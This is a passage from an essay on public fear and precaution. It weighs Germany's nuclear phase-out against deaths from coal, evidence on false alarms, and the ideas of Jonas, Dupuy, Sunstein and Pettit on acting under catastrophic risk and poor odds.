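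Coal deaths also attract less attention than a nuclear accident. Air pollution slightly raises the risk of death for a great many people, and nobody can trace a particular death to a particular power station. The Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) compares this with transport in France, where road accidents kill more than 3,000 people a year but plane and train crashes, which kill far fewer, cause more emotion.

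### How much was due to fear

Germans had been protesting against nuclear power since the 1970s, and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster spread fallout over much of the country. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office in 1998, banned new reactors and negotiated a plan to close the existing ones by about 2022. In 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right government postponed the last closure to the 2030s. Within weeks of the Fukushima accident, some 250,000 people had joined protests and Merkel had taken the eight older reactors offline. By the end of May the government had restored the 2022 deadline.

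The accident mostly made Germany return to a plan it had abandoned a few months earlier. Jarvis and colleagues measure the cost of the response to Fukushima against Merkel's extension. The cost would be much lower against the older plan, because some of the eight reactors would probably have closed within a few years anyway.

Merkel also had political reasons to act. Baden-Württemberg, a rich state with several reactors, held an election sixteen days after the accident that led to Germany's first Green state premier. The big power companies opposed the closures, but they also owned coal plants. Jarvis and colleagues estimate that the phase-out raised the operating profits of hard coal plants by 64%, which may have softened the companies' opposition.

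In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans still supported the phase-out, which a brief panic can't explain. The government kept to the phase-out even during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, delaying the last closures only until April 2023.

Some of the reaction was a response to evidence. Merkel, who trained as a physicist, said the accident had changed her mind because it happened in a country as technically advanced as Japan. That was a good reason to raise her estimate of the risk, but not to 10%, let alone one in three.

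The accident made more difference in Japan, which had planned to get about half its electricity from nuclear power by 2030. It also gave the Japanese better reasons to worry, since their other reactors were in an earthquake zone too and had been approved by the same regulators. There was a good case for inspecting every reactor, but a weaker one for keeping nearly all of them closed for several winters, because the inspectors could have checked the safest sites first.

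### Missed warnings

Better precautions might have prevented the Fukushima accident. In 2008 the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power, calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres, far higher than the site's defences, could hit the plant, but it put off building better ones. In 2012 a parliamentary inquiry called the accident man-made.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) and its 2001 predecessor describe many cases in which people had evidence of a danger and failed to act. A British factory inspector reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban all asbestos until 1999. Other cases include lead in petrol, mercury poisoning around Minamata Bay in Japan, and a pesticide that made many men who worked with it sterile.

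It isn't clear that more fear would have helped. The companies that sold these products had money at stake, and some industries paid scientists to cast doubt on the evidence. Officials knew that if they admitted a danger, the public would expect them to act and the industry might accuse them of creating hysteria. Public alarm can sometimes overcome this kind of resistance, as it seems to have done with nuclear testing, but the agency's case studies don't measure how afraid anyone was.

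### Alleged false alarms

Critics of regulation argue that governments also make the opposite mistake and restrict things that are safe. The editors of the 2001 volume asked industry representatives for examples but received none they thought suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, interviewed experts and searched for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares". They compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a few works, written mainly by critics of regulation.

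They counted a case as a real false alarm only if it met two conditions. Regulators had to have acted against a suspected danger, and later evidence had to show, with at least 67% confidence, that the activity did not pose that danger. This is how their verdicts add up:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
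| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the danger | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one danger could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The best documented of the four false alarms is the American swine flu programme of 1976. In January, twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a virus resembling the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918–19, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population against an epidemic that never occurred. About 40 million people had been vaccinated when doctors noticed that some were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases, including six deaths, and the government suspended the programme.

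One expert adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread. The head of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues apparently rejected this during a coffee break, because they thought distribution would take too long. Their worry was reasonable, since most of the vaccine in the 1957 pandemic had arrived too late. Hansen and Tickner think that even with hindsight the decision to vaccinate everyone was not obviously wrong. A government that prepared only for epidemics that were certain to happen would be unprepared for most epidemics.

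The other false alarms were less dramatic. American regulators required a cancer warning on saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but the mechanism does not seem to operate in people. Regulators were also slow to approve irradiated food. In 1971 the government had farmers plant extra corn to offset expected losses from a crop disease, which turned out to be much milder than the year before.

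Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. Their evidence can't support this, because neither group of cases is representative. The agency chose its missed warnings because they had gone badly, and the 88 cases are complaints that critics happened to make. At most, the count shows that those critics were rarely right by Hansen and Tickner's standard. To find out how often precautions are unnecessary, researchers would have to pick precautions at random and follow them up.

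Even among the 88 cases, the proportion of false alarms depends on which cases are counted. Four in 88 is about 5%, but 32 of the cases were unsettled, and regulators had never acted in another 11. Hansen and Tickner classed a different 32 as either a real danger or a false alarm, and four of those 32 is one in eight.

Their definition also leaves out the kind of mistake that Germany may have made. Nuclear accidents do happen, so the phase-out could not count as a false alarm even if its costs were a hundred times its benefits. They argue that American utilities stopped building reactors mainly because of money. By late 1975, more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors. This is a fair point about the causes, but they don't estimate deaths from the coal burned instead, which are the main cost in the German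 study.

The Scientific Alliance, in a comment that Cambridge Network published, accused the European Environment Agency of writing a political document and objected that an alarm could do harm even if no regulation followed. It gave the good example of the MMR vaccine, which many British parents refused for their children after a small study suggested a link with autism. But the comment wrongly claimed that Hansen and Tickner considered the link unsettled. They reported that large studies had found no link, and they excluded the case because no government had restricted the vaccine.

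False alarms may also be harder to discover than missed warnings. A missed warning eventually produces victims, but once a government bans a product, researchers may have little reason to find out whether it was safe. Saccharin and irradiated food became two of the most thoroughly tested hazards, but both were still on sale.

### What regulators should do about public fear

Cass Sunstein, whose work on probability neglect came up earlier, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that expert officials protected from political pressure should make the decisions. He wants them to compare costs and benefits, which forces them to consider the dangers a precaution creates as well as the one it prevents.

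Sunstein's method would almost certainly have favoured inspecting Germany's reactors and keeping the sound ones open, because it counts coal deaths whether or not anyone is afraid of them. But the method depends on experts, and protecting officials from public fear does not make them independent of the companies they regulate. Japan's nuclear regulators faced little pressure from a frightened public and a lot from the industry, and the parliamentary inquiry blamed the accident on the regulators' closeness to the industry.

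The psychologist Paul Slovic thinks the public's feelings reflect things that experts leave out. In a 1979 study, he and two colleagues asked several groups to rank thirty activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, put nuclear power first, while a group of experts put it twentieth. Yet the League's members expected it to kill very few people in an ordinary year. They worried about a disastrous year, and about a danger they could neither control nor see. Jarvis and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that people greatly overestimate nuclear accidents. Both interpretations may be right, because many participants imagined accidents that killed tens of thousands of people.

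On Slovic's view, a German official should have asked what the calculation omitted, such as the loss of a home town or the burden of waste on later generations. These losses are real, but they would justify the phase-out only if they made an accident at least ten times as bad as its estimated financial cost, which already includes much of the clean-up and compensation.

Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues that emotions can help people recognise moral facts. Someone who is indignant about a reactor near her home may have noticed that she carries the risk while others get the electricity, and that nobody asked for her consent. Cost-benefit analysis adds up the harm but leaves out whether people agreed to it. Roeser accepts that emotions can be mistaken, so she wants the public and experts to discuss them and examine the reasons behind them.

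Her argument gives the reactor's neighbours a legitimate complaint, but people who live near coal plants didn't consent to the pollution either. In 2011 their complaint was the stronger one, because the harm to them was certain to increase, yet few people were indignant on their behalf. The kind of discussion Roeser recommends would need to include them. If people felt nothing about the coal deaths even after hearing the figures, their emotions would be a poor guide to what was fair.

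Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that people's fears express their values. People who dislike inequality and big business tend to fear nuclear power, while those who admire enterprise and authority tend to think it safe. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005) criticised Sunstein for treating such fears as errors that experts should correct. *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (Kahan and Slovic, 2006) added that experts' judgements also depend on their outlook, and that a real commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing the public's judgements. Sunstein replied that many of these fears are mistakes about facts. A person's values can help decide how much a death from radiation matters compared with a death from coal smoke, but not how many deaths of each kind there will be.

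Kahan's account fits Germany better than it fits Japan. German opposition to nuclear power went back decades and outlasted the alarm over Fukushima, and Germans were willing to pay €26 billion in 2017 alone for the switch to renewables. But as Huang (2008) points out in *Diverse Conceptions of Emotions in Risk Regulation*, a reply to Kahan, people of different ages, genders and races perceive risks differently, so a government that follows public feeling still has to decide whose feelings to follow.

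The 81% who supported the phase-out may have thought it was worth the extra deaths from coal, or they may never have heard of those deaths. Jarvis and colleagues think few people understand how much harm air pollution does. A survey would help show how much of the support came from values and how much from a mistake about the risks if it gave people the estimated deaths from coal and nuclear accidents before asking their opinion.

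## Hans Jonas's rule that the worse forecast should count for more

The philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) wanted a rule for dangers so new that nobody can make even a rough estimate of the deaths they might cause, as economists could for reactors and coal smoke. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979 in German, 1984 in English), he argued that when a technology might ruin humanity, people should give the worse forecast more weight than the better one. He also thought they should make themselves afraid on purpose, because fear would show them what they stood to lose. He called this the "heuristics of fear", a heuristic being a method for finding things out.

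Coronel Tarancón (2023) recounts in *La sabiduría del temor* that Jonas left Germany after the Nazis came to power, fought them in the British army, and returned to find that they had murdered his mother at Auschwitz. But Jonas's own book is mostly about slower disasters, in which growing consumption, population and technical power gradually wreck the natural world. He thought ordinary fear would mostly be enough to prevent a nuclear war.

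### The argument

Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, quotes the main passages. They amount to an argument in five steps:

1. Technology now has effects that reach further than anyone can predict.
2. People often discover what they value by imagining its loss. In Jonas's words, "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want."
3. Some losses are final. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to put the mistake right.
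4. Nobody may therefore gamble with the existence of humanity, or with what makes people human.
5. Since the stakes are so high and predictions so poor, the prophecy of doom should take priority over the prophecy of bliss.

In the second step, people learn from their fear what they value, not how likely a danger is. Jonas mentions Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which a government breeds people for their jobs and keeps them content with drugs. A reader who recoils from this learns that she wants more from life than contentment, even if no such society will ever exist. The novel also helps explain the fourth step, because Jonas wanted to protect people's capacity to take responsibility, which they could lose without dying out.

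He offered the fourth step as an axiom. It rests partly on a further premise, that a world containing purposes is better than one without any. He admitted in an endnote that his case for it "exploits a spontaneous preference". Most readers probably share the preference. The word "never" is harder to accept, because almost any large project has some tiny chance of contributing to a disaster.

The fifth step doesn't specify how much extra weight the worse forecast should get. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if a virus has more than a 2% chance of escaping, and one adviser tells the minister the chance is 1% while another says 5%. Jonas would have her act on the 5% forecast if an escape could end humanity, but his rule wouldn't apply if it could only close a laboratory.

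### A fear that people have to work at

Jonas wanted a "spiritual" fear rather than panic, one that people produce in themselves by thinking. It differs from the fear of violent death described by the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, which overcomes people when they face the threat. Hobbes's kind of fear does little for people who will live two centuries from now, because nobody alive today will share their fate. Jonas said people have two duties: to picture what might happen to later generations, using the best available science, and then to let themselves be affected by it. He called this fear a useful "first word" in the search for what is good, and Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The Heuristics of Fear*, adds that he didn't want it to become paralysing.

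It may be hard to control such a fear. Participants in the November 2001 experiment who wrote about their fear of terrorism became more pessimistic even about unrelated dangers. A scientist who follows Jonas's advice may likewise make a worse forecast because she is afraid, and his rule would then give that forecast extra weight, so her fear would count twice. She could reduce the problem by writing down her forecast before she imagines the worst.

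### Jonas's answer to Bloch

The book's German title, *Das Prinzip Verantwortung*, echoes *Das Prinzip Hoffnung* (*The Principle of Hope*) by the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch. Bloch thought human beings were unfinished and took their utopian hopes seriously as signs of what they could become. Jonas worried that such hopes would combine with the drive to master nature through technology. According to Coronel Tarancón, Jonas also thought, unlike Bloch, that hope mostly projects people's present idea of themselves into the future, while a threat can teach them something new about what they are. Jonas later admitted that he had been too harsh on Bloch.

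Jonas called hope a condition for action and accepted that in some periods hope and daring should lead, but he thought his own was not one of them. He was following Aristotle's advice to lean away from the fault one is more prone to.

This makes his rule depend on the claim that people are too hopeful about technology. As with the minister whose calm estimate was too low, extra fear helps only if it corrects an underestimate of the danger. It could have helped the operators of the Fukushima plant, who put off building better tsunami defences, but not Americans in late 2001, who already expected far too many attacks.

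### Warnings that make themselves false

If people follow Jonas's rule, act on a warning and avoid the disaster, the warning will look wrong, and they may pay less attention to the next one. Jonas thought it would be deeply unjust to mock the people who gave the first one: "To have been wrong may be their merit."

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy has written several books about this problem. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he observes that nobody thanks prophets of doom if the disaster comes, and people ridicule them if it doesn't.

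Jonas's defence is fair, but anyone who has raised a false alarm can use it too. To tell a false alarm from a warning that worked, people have to find out what would have happened without the precautions. Rowe and Martin's experiment on mice did this for gene splicing, but nobody can run such a test on a catastrophe that would have killed everyone.

Dupuy thinks a deeper difficulty is that people can know a catastrophe is coming and still not believe it. He quotes the philosopher Henri Bergson, who before August 1914 thought of war with Germany as both probable and impossible. More research won't help if disbelief is the obstacle.

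His model for a better warning is a version of the story of Noah by the philosopher Günther Anders. Noah is tired of predicting a flood that nobody takes seriously, so he puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only a mourner may wear. A crowd asks him who has died. He replies that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. By the day after tomorrow the flood will be in the past and nobody will be left to mourn them, so he is mourning them today. That evening a carpenter knocks at his door and offers to help build an ark so that the prediction "may become false".

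Dupuy concludes that people should treat the catastrophe as part of a fixed future and look back at the present from the day after it. He calls this enlightened doomsaying. An essay in The Philosophical Salon takes him to mean that people should accept the catastrophe as inevitable and then act to undo their fate.

### Can people prevent what they think is fated?

Taken literally, that advice is incoherent. If the flood will kill everyone whatever they do, the carpenter has no reason to build an ark. He offers to help because he thinks the forecast can still become false, so he must have understood it as a forecast of what will happen if nobody acts.

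Forecasts of that kind are common and involve no paradox. French traffic bulletins warn of jams so that some drivers will leave at another time, and the forecasters haven't made a mistake if the roads then stay clear. Dupuy accepts this, but he doubts that a warning about what might happen is strong enough to make people believe in a catastrophe.

A forecaster who wants to say what *will* happen has to allow for how people will respond to the forecast. Suppose an accident has a 50% chance of happening if nobody expects it, and each percentage point of risk she announces leads people to take precautions that lower the chance by half a point. Announcing 100% would lower the chance to zero, and announcing zero would leave it at 50%, so both forecasts would be wrong. The only correct forecast is about 33%, because announcing it would lower the chance from 50% to about 33%.

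The accurate announcement therefore leaves a one-in-three chance of an accident, while the false announcement of 100% prevents it. This gives the forecaster a reason to exaggerate, at least until people notice and stop listening. She can avoid choosing between telling the truth and preventing the accident by telling people that the chance is 50% if they do nothing and close to zero if they take every precaution, which is true whatever they decide.

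Dupuy's own solution is to look for a forecast that stays true after people have heard it, as he thinks French economic planners once did. They aimed to describe a future attractive enough for people to want it and credible enough for them to bring it about. A forecast of catastrophe can't work like this, because people who believe it will try to prevent the catastrophe. So he adds the qualification that their actions will succeed "barring an accident". There must always be a small chance that prevention fails, because that chance keeps people careful. Robert McNamara thought the world had just been lucky to survive the many times the Cold War nearly turned nuclear. Dupuy suggests that these near misses may also have kept people from becoming complacent.

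Dupuy (2020) has since rejected the fatalist reading in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, where he criticises French writers who say industrial society is certain to collapse by about 2030. Others had credited him with the idea that people are most likely to avoid a catastrophe if they believe it is certain, which he calls absurd. He distinguishes a certain event, which people would have to know about now, from a necessary one, which may look inevitable only once it has happened. He wants the weight on the catastrophe to be as small as possible, and agrees with the philosopher Karl Jaspers that people who are sure of war help to cause it, as do people who are sure of peace, because they grow careless.

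This version makes more sense but is less distinctive. It comes close to saying that a disaster is very unlikely as long as people keep fearing it, which is a conditional forecast like the traffic bulletin. Dupuy denies that ordinary probabilities can describe it and borrows the idea of superposed states from quantum mechanics, but a government could follow his advice without accepting any of that.

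Noah's mourning may still be useful as an exercise of the imagination. The experiment on hypothetical electric shocks suggested that a vivid danger can move people even when they know it is unlikely. Calling the danger fated could even backfire. Dupuy himself cites a researcher who found that communities seem to recognise a risk only to the extent that they think solutions exist. If so, Noah would have done better to show people how they could survive the flood.

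### When every option is dangerous

Dinneen reports that scholars generally credit Jonas with the theory behind the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a possible harm before anyone has proved it. Jonas never used the term, and Germany had adopted a forerunner of the principle in its environmental policy in the mid-1970s, before his book came out.

Versions of the precautionary principle now appear in at least fourteen international documents, and some are much stronger than others. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of environmentalists, scientists and officials issued in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out an activity.

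Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the principle's strong version gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. In Germany, for example, keeping nuclear reactors open risked an accident and closing them meant more deaths from coal smoke, so a minister who had to prove that her choice was safe could not have done either.

He thinks the principle looks workable only because people don't see all the risks. They notice what they might lose from a new technology more than the benefits they would miss without it. They tend to assume that nature is benign. They worry about dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, and overlook others, such as heat waves. They often neglect probability, and they forget that regulations have side effects.

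Jonas has a good reply, because his rule covers only losses that humanity could never recover from. Deaths from coal smoke and from a reactor accident are both terrible, but neither would end humanity, so his rule allows either choice and the minister can compare them. A weaker precautionary principle avoids the problem in another way. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) explains that some people treat the principle as a requirement on how to decide, not what to decide. Such a requirement might oblige researchers to investigate a hazard before going ahead, as Berg and his colleagues did in 1974.

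Sunstein's objection applies again when both options could be ruinous. Szilárd feared in 1939 that Hitler might get an atomic bomb first, but building one himself would create a weapon that might one day destroy the world. Someone facing two dreadful forecasts has to ask which disaster is more likely and which would be easier to recover from, and Jonas's rule doesn't help with that.

### Bad futures are easier to imagine

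A project usually succeeds only if many things go right. Suppose a new technology needs all twenty of its safeguards to work, and each has an independent 99% chance of working. The chance of success is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, yet people can describe twenty ways for the project to fail and only one way for it to succeed. Anyone who judges the risk by counting the ways to fail will be much too pessimistic, and people can think of more of them as they learn more about a technology.

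Jonas asked people to look for frightening stories, so this is a serious problem for him. He could answer that he uses the stories to find out what matters and leaves the forecasts to scientists. But in the fifth step of his argument he tells people to act on the worse forecast, and someone with enough imagination can always think of a worse one.

He could also answer that powerful groups favour hopeful forecasts. Companies and their investors have good reason to picture success in detail, and American biologists won grants for work towards mirror cells before anyone had studied the danger closely. This is a reason to pay some people to look for dangers, but not to treat every danger they find as real, so the rule needs a test of whether a threat is realistic.

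### Tyranny and useful lies

Jonas doubted that people in rich countries would give up much of their comfort for later generations. He therefore considered whether a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny" might do better than a democracy, and whether a more modest kind of Marxism might inspire the necessary sacrifices. He also discussed Plato's "noble lie", a falsehood rulers tell for the public good, and thought politicians might have to present a policy based on fear as one based on hope. He wanted people to change "freely if possible, compelled if necessary".

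His defenders deny that he was recommending any of this. Dinneen argues that Jonas describes the prospect of tyranny to frighten people into changing their habits before it comes true. Franzini Tibaldeo calls these remarks provocative and thinks Jonas wanted people to avoid an ecological tyranny at all costs. Jonas did hope that the grim truth might inspire most people without lies. But he said plainly enough that he would accept compulsion as a last resort, so the defence is only partly convincing.

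A better reply applies Jonas's own rule. A tyranny with modern technology might last a very long time, and it would take away the freedom and responsibility he most wanted to preserve. The worse forecast for such a government should therefore count heavily against it.

Lies would also stop people from discovering that they had feared the wrong thing. At Los Alamos, the secrecy around Rotblat's departure kept other scientists from hearing why he no longer feared a German bomb. A government that lied about a danger would have to silence the experts best able to tell it that the danger had passed. Coronel Tarancón thinks strict measures could be made acceptable more openly, by showing the public a scientifically realistic picture of the catastrophe so that the measures look like the lesser evil. This can work only if people trust the scientists, and they would have less reason to after catching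 the government lying.

### A narrower rule

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) discusses a more careful version of Jonas's idea. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. One response is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

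The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates maximin with a choice between two options. With the first, you either get $100 or get shot, and with the second, you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you had no idea of the odds, you would be foolish to choose the first for an extra $50. But you might reasonably choose it if you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million.

Gardiner borrowed three conditions for using maximin from the political philosopher John Rawls. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the people choosing care little about the gains they would give up, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. He added that the threat must be realistic, which deals with the critic who can always imagine something worse. Sunstein's own worries suggest a further condition, that avoiding the worst outcome must not be very costly or create a comparable danger. Two cases from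 earlier sections show how much the conditions exclude:

| Condition | Creating mirror bacteria | Keeping Germany's reactors open in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities unknown | Yes | No, rough estimates existed |
| Little to gain | Probably, since chemists can make mirror molecules without them | No, the reactors supplied a lot of electricity |
| Unacceptable worst outcome | Yes | Very bad, but not final for humanity |
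| Realistic threat | Probably, though some biologists disagree | Yes |
| Avoiding it is cheap and safe | Apparently | No, coal smoke killed people |

Mirror bacteria fit Rawls's conditions about as well as any real case could. Many new technologies fail the second condition because they might bring enormous benefits. Sunstein calls the most extreme of these benefits "miracles" and points out that a government that always eliminates the worst case may eliminate miracles too. He mentions that some people think artificial intelligence carries an uncertain risk of human extinction. Others expect it to bring very large benefits, so Rawls's conditions alone aren't enough to decide what to do about it.

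Decision theorists have also found problems with maximin-like rules. Earlier proofs showed that some precise versions of the precautionary principle conflict with other criteria for choosing well, and *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends this result to cases where probabilities are unknown. This is a reason to treat the narrower rule as a rule of thumb, as Rawls did.

Ordinary arithmetic supports much of it anyway. If a project gains *G* when it is safe and loses *L* when it isn't, it is worth doing only when the probability of disaster is below

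*G* / (*G* + *L*)

If the possible loss is 10,000 units, a project that would gain 4 units is worth doing only at a risk below about 0.04%, while one that would gain 5,000 is worth doing at any risk below about 33%. A minister can use these thresholds without knowing the exact probability, by asking whether anyone can show that the risk is below them. Probably nobody can for the first project, so the worse forecast should decide the matter. For the second, she needs more than a frightening scenario to show that the risk is high.

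If the disaster would be final, the minister also can't rely on correcting her mistakes later. Dupuy points out that ecosystems may absorb damage for a long time and then suddenly collapse, so the warning comes too late. This strengthens the case for waiting while researchers find out more. But Sunstein notes that delay can be deadly too, as in the coronavirus pandemic. As with the 1974 pause, the minister has to weigh what researchers could learn against what people would lose by waiting.

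## Philosophical arguments for hope under poor odds

Jonas wanted people to act on the worse forecast when a technology might ruin humanity. Pettit (2004), in *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, describes cases in which people do better by acting on a more hopeful forecast than the one they believe. His examples are mostly personal, such as coping with a serious illness or trying to save a relationship, but the argument applies to any long project that will probably fail. A researcher who correctly gives her work a 10% chance of success may lose heart because of those odds and so reduce the chance to zero.

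### Hope as a mirror image of precaution

Pettit starts from advice for people renovating a house. If a builder agrees to do the work for $100,000, the owner should plan as if it will cost $110,000. She may still believe the builder's figure, but she puts that belief "offline" when she chooses the furniture, because running out of money would be so bad.

A fixed figure also stops her from changing her plans with every piece of news. If a material gets cheaper, she doesn't order a better kitchen. In theory, she could reach the same budget by combining her actual probability estimates with a strong dislike of overspending. Pettit thinks this would be useless advice for most people, who don't know their own estimates that precisely and would keep revising them.

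He thinks hope works like precaution, but for good outcomes instead of bad ones. People hope in the full sense when they act as if a good outcome were going to happen, or had a good chance of happening, whatever they believe about the odds. This protects them from losing heart when the odds look bleak or keep changing, much as precaution protects them from a nasty surprise.

### A ten-year project

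Suppose five researchers start a ten-year project that has a 10% chance of success if all five stay to the end, and no chance if anyone leaves. Success would be worth 100 units and each year of work subtracts half a unit, so if nobody quits, the expected gain is 10 − 5 = 5 units.

Something goes wrong every year whether or not the project will succeed, so the setbacks are no evidence about its prospects. But they are discouraging, and any of the five researchers might quit after each one. The project needs all five to stay through ten setbacks, which gives it 50 chances to fail.

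| Chance that a researcher stays after each setback | Chance that all five finish | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 99% | 61% | 6% |
| 95% | 8% | 0.8% |

The project isn't worth starting with the least steady team. It would last about four years on average and cost about 2 units, which is more than its expected benefit of 0.8.

Doubts about colleagues make things worse. If a researcher is sure that she will stay but gives each of the other four a 95% chance of staying after each setback, she should put the chance of success at only 1.3%, so she may decide to leave too. Pettit thinks groups solve this problem by openly agreeing to act as if everyone will do their part. That may take less pretence than he suggests, because people who promise publicly are probably more likely to stay.

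In this example, hope only stops the team from wasting a real 10% chance, and it can't make a bad project worthwhile. If the ten years used up 20 units, the team would lose 10 units on average even if nobody quit, but researchers who acted as if the chance were 50% would expect to gain 30. People need their real odds to make a decision, even if pretending that the odds are better can help them carry it out.

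Researchers also need the real odds to know when to stop. Suppose an experiment after five years lowers the chance of success from 10% to 4%. The remaining five years cost 2.5 units and have an expected benefit of 4, so the team should carry on even though its chances have more than halved. If the experiment lowered the chance to 2%, the expected benefit would be only 2 and the team should stop. Researchers who agreed in advance when to stop could ignore ordinary setbacks and still respond to one that made the work no longer worthwhile. The Manhattan Project had no such rule, and the work continued after the threat from Germany had ended.

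### Acting on odds one doesn't believe

Pettit thinks people can act on a probability for years without coming to believe it, because they can openly admit that success is unlikely and that they are acting as if it weren't to keep their spirits up. He calls this make-believe rather than self-deception. But he allows that a hopeful person may ask her friends not to go through all the bad evidence, in case her hope doesn't survive it. She might then miss the experiment that cut her chance to 2%, even if she isn't lying to herself.

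The philosopher Luc Bovens (2021), in a chapter called *Hope*, is more worried. He thinks hoping makes it harder to stick to the evidence, just as having peanuts within reach makes it harder to resist them. People who vividly picture a success may lose track of what is real. They may also wrongly generalize from cases where hope improves the odds, such as jumping over a creek, to cases where it has no effect, such as the weather at a picnic.

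There is little evidence on this. *The Wages of Fear?* (McQueen, 2018) cites a review which found that people tend to think an outcome more likely when they want it more, but found only weak evidence that the wanting causes the belief. In the Amsterdam experiments, people saw what they wanted to see when they feared a loss but not when they stood to gain, so a team that dreads failure may be more likely to fool itself than one that looks forward to success. Neither the review nor the experiments examined people who deliberately act on odds they reject.

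The consequences also differ if the pretence turns into belief. The house owner who comes to believe the $110,000 figure ends up with money to spare, but an engineer who comes to believe that her untested safety device will work may not install a second one. She could follow Pettit by acting as if the device will work when she decides whether to keep developing it, and follow Jonas by not assuming this when she decides whether the reactor is safe to run.

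### Picturing an outcome and planning around it

Bovens thinks people hope for something only if they spend time imagining it. *Imaginative Hope* (Huber, 2024) retells Bovens's example of Sophie, who turns up late at a party and asks the host whether he had hoped she would come. The host believed she might come and would have liked her to. On Bovens's view, he still hadn't hoped for it if he had never given it any thought.

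On Bovens's account, people can hope without pretending that the odds are better than they are. He describes sitting beside a seriously ill loved one. He might go on hoping after he has stopped being hopeful, which means he still longs for a recovery and pictures it but no longer assumes it will come. Pettit's kind of hope is closer to what Bovens calls being hopeful.

Bovens thinks the imagining gives people resolve, helps them find new ways to reach a goal, and can encourage them to take good risks. He describes a coin-toss bet that the economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague, who would either win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused a single bet but was willing to take a hundred. Over a hundred tosses he would lose money only if he lost at least 67 of them, which has a less than 1 in 2,000 chance of happening. Bovens thinks he should have taken the single bet too, since life offers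 many good bets and people who accept them tend to do well in the long run. Hope helps people accept such bets by drawing their attention to the possible gain, while fear makes them notice the possible loss and so helps them refuse bad bets.

This is good advice for someone who can afford to lose $100, but Bovens accepts that the bet would be bad for someone desperately short of money. A gamble with humanity's survival is worse still, because there would be no later bets to make up for a loss.

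According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of Bovens object that imagining success doesn't always amount to hope, since people in despair can also picture the thing they have given up on. In *How We Hope* (2013), Martin argues instead that hoping means treating certain feelings, plans and daydreams as justified. Her main example, according to Stonestreet's review, is a pair of cancer patients, Alan and Bess. Two such patients may want a cure equally and agree that the chance is below 1%, yet one may hope for it much more than the other. According to Martin, the more hopeful patient takes her wish for a cure as a reason to plan around it, and regards 1% as enough to permit this.

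Martin objects that people who hope under poor odds don't treat a 1% chance as if it were 25%, as Pettit claims they do. McQueen gives the example of an injured hiker who rightly puts her chance of survival at 10%. The hiker thinks about a family holiday in six months and works out which colleagues could cover for her, and she keeps looking for a way out while knowing that she will probably die. The hope Martin describes seems safer for dangerous technology, because an engineer who has it always keeps the real odds in mind. The kind Pettit describes may be better at keeping people steady when their estimates keep changing.

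Some people hope for things without thinking their hope is justified. Bovens once applied for a prestigious fellowship, knowing it was the sensible choice, but found himself hoping to spend the year in a snowed-in cabin in Montana instead.

### When despair is a mistake

Despair can be reasonable. In *Climate Change* (2014), the political theorist McKinnon points out that people are better off giving up an aim that really is impossible. She thinks despair is tragic when somebody abandons a worthwhile aim because they wrongly believe it can't succeed. She told The Irish Times (2022) that her students have to know the truth about climate change, but that it might leave them in too much despair to act.

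McKinnon's article addresses people who despair because they think their own emissions make no difference. She uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Shelly Kagan, in which a torture machine has a thousand switches and each seems to add too little current for the victim to notice. He feels nothing when all the switches are off and is in agony when they are all on. Kagan argues that the victim's answer to "are you in pain?" must change at some point, so at least one switch makes a noticeable difference. McKinnon concludes that any person's emissions might be the ones that make climate change noticeably worse. Nobody can be certain that cutting their emissions is useless, so there is room for hope.

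This is too weak a reply to despair, because McKinnon shows only that success is possible, and her own definition of despair includes thinking success extremely unlikely. A better argument would use the size of the stakes. If the pain gets noticeably worse at every hundredth switch, a person who flips one has a 1% chance of causing that whole increase. A 1% chance of preventing a serious harm may well be worth some trouble, depending on how serious the harm is and how much trouble it takes to prevent, as with the minister's precaution.

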